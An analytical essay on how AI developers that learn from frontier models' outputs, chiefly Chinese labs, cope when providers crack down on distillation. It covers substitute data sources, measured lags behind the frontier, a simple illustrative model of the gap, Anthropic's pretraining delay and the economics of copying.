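On 23 November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on its existing base of about 750 billion parameters. The model's looped design passes text through the same layers more than once, which adds computation for each token without adding parameters. Zhipu said this brought it to the level of models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, according to 罗 (2026), in *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域*. The day before the release, 快科技's *憋了近百天 3万亿参数国产AI巨兽还没到* (2026) described the model as a way to fill a gap in the product line, clearly better than GLM-5.3 but not a match for the American flagships. Zhipu opened the API on 2 December at the same price as the previous model, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026).

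GLM-5.3, from August, had also reused an existing base. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* describes it as a post-training-only release, meaning that Zhipu changed only the stages after pretraining. Zhipu could therefore release two better models in a little over three months while it waited for the larger base.

This is mild evidence against a severe shortage of teacher data. Outside text is used mostly in the stages that Zhipu was reworking, so a serious shortage should have held back GLM-5.4 as well. But Zhipu may have used text it had collected in the summer. A 3-trillion-parameter model may also lose more without a frontier teacher than a smaller one would, since Busbridge and colleagues found that larger students benefit from stronger teachers.

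### Switching to another closed model

Switching providers is the easiest response, because the follower can keep the rest of its training method. Other developers besides Moonshot are doing this. The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported in early December that many Chinese developers were rushing to extract capabilities from the latest Gemini models.

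Gemini 4 Argon, the new teacher, has cost $20 per million output tokens since 1 December. At that price, answering a million prompts with 8,000 tokens each would cost $160,000, half of what it would cost with Anthropic or OpenAI. It may also be no worse as a teacher, since small students often learn best from a model that is not the strongest available.

A follower that switches teachers has to redo some of its work. Google hides its models' reasoning, so a follower switching to them has to find a new way to extract it. Nathan Lambert notes that even the OpenThoughts and Olmo teams, which work in the open and can choose their teachers, had a very hard time adapting their training recipes to stronger teachers.

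This source of text may also be cut off. *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which summarises a story in The Information, reports that Google DeepMind is banning suspicious accounts and preparing further measures. But until every frontier provider has good defences, harvesters can move to whichever has the weakest. Anthropic's 90 to 99% cut in the data taken from Claude is therefore an upper limit on what followers lost, and they may have lost far less.

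### Open-weight teachers

Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, used an open-weight teacher openly and lawfully for its first model, Inkling. It pretrained the model itself, on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. It then began supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data from open-weight models, among them Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka's notes on the release. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) also names Kimi K2.5. The section on synthetic data in Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation* confirms that the company generates and uses such data but doesn't name a teacher.

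Kimi's text was only a starting point for Inkling. Most of the computing after pretraining went to reinforcement learning, in which the model made more than 30 million attempts at tasks, 25 times the number of examples in OpenThoughts 3. Axios points out that the company was targeting customers who want to adapt a model rather than trying to beat OpenAI or Anthropic on benchmarks. Inkling therefore shows that a developer can begin without a closed teacher, but it is weak evidence about whether one can reach the frontier that way.

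Open-weight teachers are cheap and permanently available, but they are less useful to the most advanced followers. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Thinking Machines Lab could therefore learn from Moonshot's models, but Moonshot's open-weight teachers are limited to its own models and those of close rivals.

The open teachers may also depend on the closed ones. *To Distill, or Not to Distill?*, an essay by the American venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, describes American companies building products on Chinese open-weight models that were allegedly trained on outputs extracted from American frontier models. If that is right, blocking extraction by developers in China would eventually leave American start-ups with weaker teachers too. Sequoia also cites reports that Chinese authorities have discussed limiting foreign access to the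 country's best models, though they have announced no policy. If they limited access, foreign developers would keep the versions they had already downloaded, but those would gradually fall behind.

Sequoia proposes that American labs sell vetted companies in allied countries the right to train on their models' outputs. The models on offer would be some way behind the frontier and lack the most sensitive biological and cyber abilities, and their use would be metered and audited. Sequoia has an interest in this plan because it invests in the kind of start-ups that would benefit. Still, a legal way to buy teacher outputs would help developers who now obey the terms and go without.

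### Paying people

Followers could also buy worked solutions from human specialists, as American labs do. Beren Millidge suspects that Chinese labs avoid this because organising people is expensive, slow and annoying.

Rough arithmetic supports the complaint. A reasoning trace of 8,000 tokens is about 6,000 words. A specialist writing 1,000 words an hour would need six hours for one trace, and a million traces would take 3,000 people a year of full-time work. No follower will replace its whole fine-tuning set this way, but a thousand traces would take three people a year, or 36 people one month.

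Specialists are probably more useful for writing problems and checking answers, because a model can attempt the same problem many times in reinforcement learning. Inkling's developers trained it partly on tasks that people created. A Chinese follower would first have to find good suppliers, and Kevin Xu's hosts had struggled to find them.

### Starting with no teacher at all

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known model that learned to reason without a teacher's traces. It went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek rewarded it only for correct answers and for using a set layout that separated the working from the answer. Attempts in which the model happened to check its steps or try another approach succeeded more often, so training made these habits more common, and the responses grew longer.

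R1-Zero scored only two points below R1 on the 2024 AIME, although R1 had example data and further training. The two were also close on MATH-500, at 95.9% and 97.3%. R1-Zero was much worse at programming, scoring 50.0% on LiveCodeBench against R1's 65.9%. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages.

DeepSeek dealt with the readability problem by fine-tuning the base model on a few thousand long worked solutions, called cold-start data, before reinforcement learning. Some of these were R1-Zero's own outputs that people had tidied up, so not all the examples had to come from another company's model. It is hard to tell how much the cold-start data added to R1's programming score, because R1 also went through a much larger round of fine-tuning on its own filtered answers and a second round of reinforcement learning.

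Millidge concedes that training without cold-start data was less efficient and "slightly wonky". Neither R1-Zero nor the Microsoft model he also cites is a perfectly clean example of training without other models' outputs, because both were probably trained on web pages that contained some.

A follower can also fine-tune its model on that model's own correct answers, then repeat with the improved model. The cost depends almost entirely on how often the model answers correctly. The table assumes the same success rate on every problem, 8,000 tokens per attempt and DeepSeek's peak price of $3.96 per million tokens. A developer running its own model would pay less.

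| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 16 attempts | Attempts per correct answer | Cost of a million correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost 100% | 2 | $63,000 |
| 15.6% (R1-Zero's starting point on the AIME) | 93% | 6.4 | $203,000 |
| 1% | 15% | 100 | $3.2 million |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1,000 | $32 million |

The same million answers would cost $320,000 from a flagship model that was always right. A follower's own model is therefore cheaper on tasks where it succeeds more than about 10% of the time, but impractical on tasks where it almost never succeeds.

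### New fields

Lacking a strong teacher hurts most in fields where the follower's model hardly ever succeeds. In reinforcement learning, if all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them about the solution. R1-Zero's base model could already solve about one in six AIME problems, so it had plenty of successes to learn from. A follower's model may have almost none on research-level physics problems, such as the CritPt problems Lambert mentions.

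Without the strongest teachers, a follower can start with easier problems in the same field and work up, pay specialists for the first thousand or so solutions, which is as much human work as it can afford, or wait for another developer to release an open-weight model that is good at such problems. Once the follower's model solves these problems occasionally, reinforcement learning can continue the training. A small amount of good text in the right field could therefore help a follower more than another hundred million exchanges about ordinary programming. Small collections are also the hardest for providers to detect.

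Fields where answers can't be checked automatically are harder still, because the follower needs another model to judge them, and its own model will pick up the judge's biases.

### Which stages slow down

Pretraining should hardly slow down without frontier teachers. Most of its text comes from the web, and a developer can have its own earlier models write the synthetic part, which Millidge suspects Western labs already do. Supervised fine-tuning and midtraining are affected first. In maths and programming, the follower can replace most of the lost text with answers from its own model or an open-weight teacher, but this takes more computing and some weeks of adjusting the recipe. The estimate of some weeks is a guess, since no developer has published a figure.

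In fields where a follower's model already succeeds, the main part of reinforcement learning should continue as before, because it trains on the model's own attempts. Millidge notes that adding another model's attempts makes the training worse. The follower may build its training tasks somewhat more slowly with help from an open-weight model than with help from Claude. The long delays should come in new fields and last until the follower finds its first few thousand good solutions.

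Most of these substitutes replace a teacher's text with the follower's own computing, which the chip rule makes scarcer for companies that rent it abroad. Yam News, citing The Information, reports that Moonshot has cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre and is looking for capacity in Europe. Zhipu has partly switched on a data centre of its own that runs on Chinese chips. Moonshot is more likely than Zhipu to lack the computing to replace its teachers.

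## What happens to followers if frontier training slows or stops

If frontier training stopped, followers would probably catch up to the last public models and then progress at whatever pace they could manage alone. That pace is hard to predict because followers have always had stronger models to learn from, so their record mixes their own progress with what they learned from the leaders.

### How far behind followers are now

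Published estimates of how far open-weight models lag the frontier range from about three to ten months, partly because they measure different things. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, starts with an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index and counts back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. Epoch AI uses its own Capabilities Index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran its own tests for NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from tests with private ones. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government institute's estimate, which covers only hacking skills.

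| Source | Follower | Lag | Gap in index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 93 days | 31 |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days | 45 |
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average | 8 |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese models | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | |
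| NIST, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months | |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models, public tests | 4–6 months | |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models, private tests | 8–10 months | |
| Semafor, August 2026 | Best open models, hacking skills | 4–7 months | |

The two sets of points come from different scales, so 31 points on one isn't necessarily worse than 8 on the other. The groups of models also differ, because Amazon is American and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed.

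A lag counted in days also grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although neither Kimi nor the closed model it had matched, Claude Fable 5.1, had changed.

A model can reach a rival's level within months and still be far behind the best model. In June, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached that level, but Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, which scored 60. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses this example to distinguish the lag at a given level from the distance to the best model. That distance can change quickly. In October, K3.1 Pro was three points behind the best closed model on the same index (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Six weeks later it was 11 to 12 points behind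 the top closed models (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). A change in the index may explain part of the wider gap, since Gemini 4 Argon's score also fell from 53 in October to 50 in November.

A gap in points doesn't convert neatly into months either. Epoch AI found that the frontier has gained about 14 points a year on its index since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, 8 points would take about seven months, but the measured lag was four. The frontier probably moved faster than that in early 2026, or in bigger jumps.

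How far behind followers appear depends most on the choice of test. They look several months further behind on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because they tune their models to the public tests or because public questions leak into training data. The gap can also vary widely by skill, as hacking shows. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. On Raschka's general measure, the same model was only 95 days behind at its release.

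### A simple model of the gap

A small model shows how the gap would respond if conditions changed. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. The frontier gains $g$ points a month. The follower gains $s$ points a month from its own computing, staff and research, plus $k$ times the gap from learning from the frontier. If $G$ is the gap, then

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = g - s - kG$$

With $g=2$, $s=1$ and $k=0.25$, the gap settles at $(g-s)/k = 4$ points. The follower then gains one point a month from its own work and one from the frontier model's outputs, so it improves as fast as the frontier and stays two months behind.

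If providers cut off access completely and $k$ fell to zero, the follower would still improve, but at half its previous speed, and the gap would grow by 1 point a month. After a year the follower would be 16 points, or eight months, behind. In practice $k$ would not fall to zero, because it covers everything a follower learns from the leaders, including published research, hired staff and open-weight models. If blocking access cut $k$ by two fifths, to 0.15, the gap would settle at about 6.7 points.

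If access stays open but the frontier stops improving, the follower at first gains 2 points a month. Its gains slow as it has less left to learn, and it catches up after about 2.8 months. From then on it gains 1 point a month, so a year after the frontier stops improving, the follower is about 9 points ahead of it.

Companies could also keep improving their frontier models in private while the released models stay the same. The follower can learn only from the released models, so it catches up with them after 2.8 months, as before. By then the private frontier is 5.5 points ahead of the follower, and after a year it is almost 15 points ahead. Anyone comparing only released models at that point would think the follower led the frontier by 9 points. Raschka's figures also leave out private models, and he notes that companies may have reached the scores earlier with them.

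#### Why today's gap doesn't settle the answer

Many combinations of $s$ and $k$ produce the same gap. All four followers in the table below are 4 points behind a frontier that gains 2 points a month.

| Follower's own gain per month ($s$) | Learning from the frontier ($k$) | Access cut: gap after a year | Frontier frozen: months to draw level | Frontier frozen: follower's lead after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
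| 1.8 | 0.05 | 6.4 | 2.1 | 17.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 16.0 | 2.8 | 9.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 23.2 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 28.0 | never | none |

The first follower in the table would barely be affected by losing its teacher models. The last would stop improving as soon as it lost them, and if the frontier froze, it would slowly catch up to the frontier but never pass it. Beren Millidge thinks Chinese labs could manage without American models, which would put those labs near the top of the table. The American security agencies think distillation is the core of the labs' strategy, which would put them near the bottom. Even careful measurements of lag can't show which view is right, because a follower's lag is the same in every row.

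### What sets a follower's own pace

Epoch AI gives reasons to expect a low $s$ from developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing. Such a developer often doesn't have enough computing to test an idea at large scale, so it may not find out whether the idea works. Many of the most important inventions, including modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. The leaders can also pay more, and junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

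A shortage of computing power can force a developer to be inventive. DeepSeek, for example, produced new ways to save memory and to run reinforcement learning. A follower with small training runs also loses less when a risky idea fails. Epoch AI still expects developers with more computing power to innovate at least as fast, though it calls its evidence limited. Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

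Part of $k$ would remain even under a complete block on model outputs. Researchers move between companies and talk to each other, and developers learn from public results what is possible. After OpenAI released o1, several developers built reasoning models within months, and a small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months. But Epoch AI points out that even a follower that instantly understood a new method would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep advancing in that time. The leaders also copy from the followers, especially those that publish their weights.

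We can't separate $s$ from $k$ using recent events, because the reported delays at Zhipu and Moonshot came when both teachers and chips were getting scarcer, and having fewer chips slows a follower's own progress. Epoch AI has guessed that distillation shrinks a tenfold computing gap severalfold, which suggests that $k$ is substantial.

The frontier's speed may also be changing. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. In the illustration, doubling $g$ to 4 while the follower stays the same triples the settled gap to 12 points. Followers can also use AI in their research, but they would have weaker models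 and fewer chips.

The model treats $s$ and $k$ as fixed, but a frozen frontier might change both. A follower that took the lead could attract more customers and investment, which would raise $s$, but it would also have to find out for itself which directions are worth trying, which could lower $s$. $k$ may also change as the gap widens, because small students often learn less from a teacher that is too far ahead.

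### Two real interruptions

In June 2026 American export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and a second model for less than three weeks. As in the case of the hidden frontier, the public level was then lower than the level Anthropic had reached. The withdrawal was too short to matter much. If the withdrawn models were 4 points better than those still on sale, the follower in the illustration would have missed about 0.6 points of learning. Moonshot released Kimi K3 two weeks after Fable 5's return, and nobody can tell from K3's score whether the withdrawal held it back.

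The second interruption was voluntary. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Anthropic wants the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic had also paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve the software that detects misuse, and had limited its own employees' use of one model (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It is moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens already moved.

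The pretraining delay slows progress at the frontier, while the pause on releases hides that progress and would make followers appear to catch up even if Anthropic's research lost no time.

#### The reasoning behind the delay

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from September, argued that companies should improve their models' abilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Its sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes laws to that end but rejects a full stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei also wants to keep export controls on chips. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the answer to worries about China as a claim that the American lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions. A passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is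 Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) puts that lead at "rarely more than 6-12 months".

In the illustration, a slower frontier narrows the gap unless chip controls also slow the follower. If the frontier's pace $g$ falls from 2 to 1.5 and the follower's own pace stays at 1, the settled gap halves to 2 points. If chip controls also lower the follower's own pace by 0.5, the gap stays at 4. If the frontier's pace falls below the follower's own, the follower eventually overtakes the frontier.

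One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspects that the crackdown on distillation made the delay easier, because Chinese companies had started to fall behind and Anthropic was less worried about them catching up. This is speculation, and Amodei didn't give it as a reason.

#### How much the delay slows the frontier

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a much smaller effect. Its model of AI progress delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks.

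If the whole frontier froze for six weeks, the gap in the illustration would shrink from 4 points to 1.5, whereas a three-day delay would shrink it by only about 0.2 points. This conversion from time to points is rough, because the forecasters modelled dangerous capabilities and not index scores, but it suggests that followers will gain very little. Other American companies also haven't stopped training, and the frontier is whichever of them is ahead.

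Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland estimates that keeping this up would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days, which Lifland thinks would delay those milestones by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) explain that the delays are fairly short because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, while a new one waits. Their result isn't independent support for Lifland's estimates, since both use the AI Futures Project's model.

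#### How long the leaders could stop

If the frontier froze, followers eight months behind would take more than eight months to draw level, because part of their speed comes from the frontier. In the illustration, the time to draw level is $\ln(g/s)/k$, which is always longer than the lag. The table applies this formula to a lag of eight months, NIST's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Follower's own pace, as a share of the frontier's | Months to draw level if it can still learn from the frozen models | Months if it can't |
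|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.4 | 8.9 |
| 50% | 11 | 16 |
| 20% | 16 | 40 |

The more a follower depends on the frontier, the longer the leaders can pause before it overtakes them. Good defences against distillation lengthen that pause only a little if the follower is nearly independent, but a lot if it isn't. A government deciding how long a pause it could risk would need an estimate of $s$, which nobody has.

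The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. It therefore wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown with China during the pause. Under such an agreement the followers would have to stop too, and their own pace would matter less than whether they complied. If the talks failed, the project would want American companies to resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

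### Whether copying discourages frontier training

Copying could also slow frontier training by making it less profitable. An old worry about inventions of all kinds is that if rivals can sell a copy soon after a product appears, the inventor may never recover the cost of developing it.

Suppose a company spends $5 billion developing a flagship model and replaces it after a year. After running costs, the model earns $1 billion a month until a competitor sells something as good, and $200 million a month after that. With a six-month lead it earns $7.2 billion, a profit of $2.2 billion. With a three-month lead it earns $4.8 billion, a loss of $200 million. The company breaks even with a lead of about 3.3 months, or five months if copies wiped out the later earnings completely. These figures are invented, but a lead in the same range as the measured lags can decide whether the investment is profitable.

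SemiAnalysis estimated Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year in August 2026. At that rate, Anthropic took in over $11 billion in the 64 days between the release of Fable 5.1 and the day anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched it. That figure overstates what Anthropic gained from its lead, because it covers all the company's products and much of it pays for computing. Still, a company with sales on that scale can earn a lot before a follower matches its model.

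Copying has also not stopped investment so far. On SemiAnalysis's average of four tests, open models closed the gap with GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, and DeepSeek-V3 nearly matched GPT-4o that December, yet frontier companies kept spending more. One reason is that a copy usually matches a model its owner is about to replace. Anthropic was already selling Fable 5.2 by the time Raschka measured Kimi K3.1 Pro against Fable 5.1. Interconnects adds that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and that many people still pay for them.

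Prices for the strongest models haven't collapsed either. K3.1 Pro came close to Claude Opus 5.5 on the Intelligence Index in October and cost half as much. But Google doubled the prices of its Gemini 4 flagships on 1 December, four weeks after K3.1 Pro became available to download. The increase ended an introductory offer, so Google may have planned it long before, but it evidently didn't expect Kimi to take most of its customers.

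Followers may also threaten a leader's profits less than other leaders do. By Amodei's account, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If another American company matches the leader after three months, the leader has already lost most of its advantage by the time a follower arrives after four to eight. Copying probably does more damage to older and cheaper models, where customers care about price. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automation work. It also predicts that closed companies will keep the hard-to-copy advantage of training directly on feedback from their users.

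Investors seemed relaxed about a slower frontier. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the opening of trading after it announced a delay to the release of its next AI model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The rise may have had other causes, such as rumours over the weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking.

If copying did reduce investment at the frontier, followers would eventually be worse off too. In the illustration, a follower that trails the frontier ends up moving at the frontier's speed, whatever its own pace. Suppose it learns to copy twice as well, raising $k$ from 0.25 to 0.5, but the leaders respond by investing less and $g$ falls from 2 to 1.5. The gap narrows from 4 points to 1. For a little under six months, the follower's model is better than it would have been if neither $k$ nor $g$ had changed, but after a year it is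 3 points worse.

Followers would also struggle to replace the leaders' spending. Interconnects attributes the long-term gap between open and closed models more to economics than to ability, because revenue funds further investment. When a developer gives its weights away, other companies can sell access to its model, and a developer that charges half the leaders' price needs twice as many customers to earn the same revenue.
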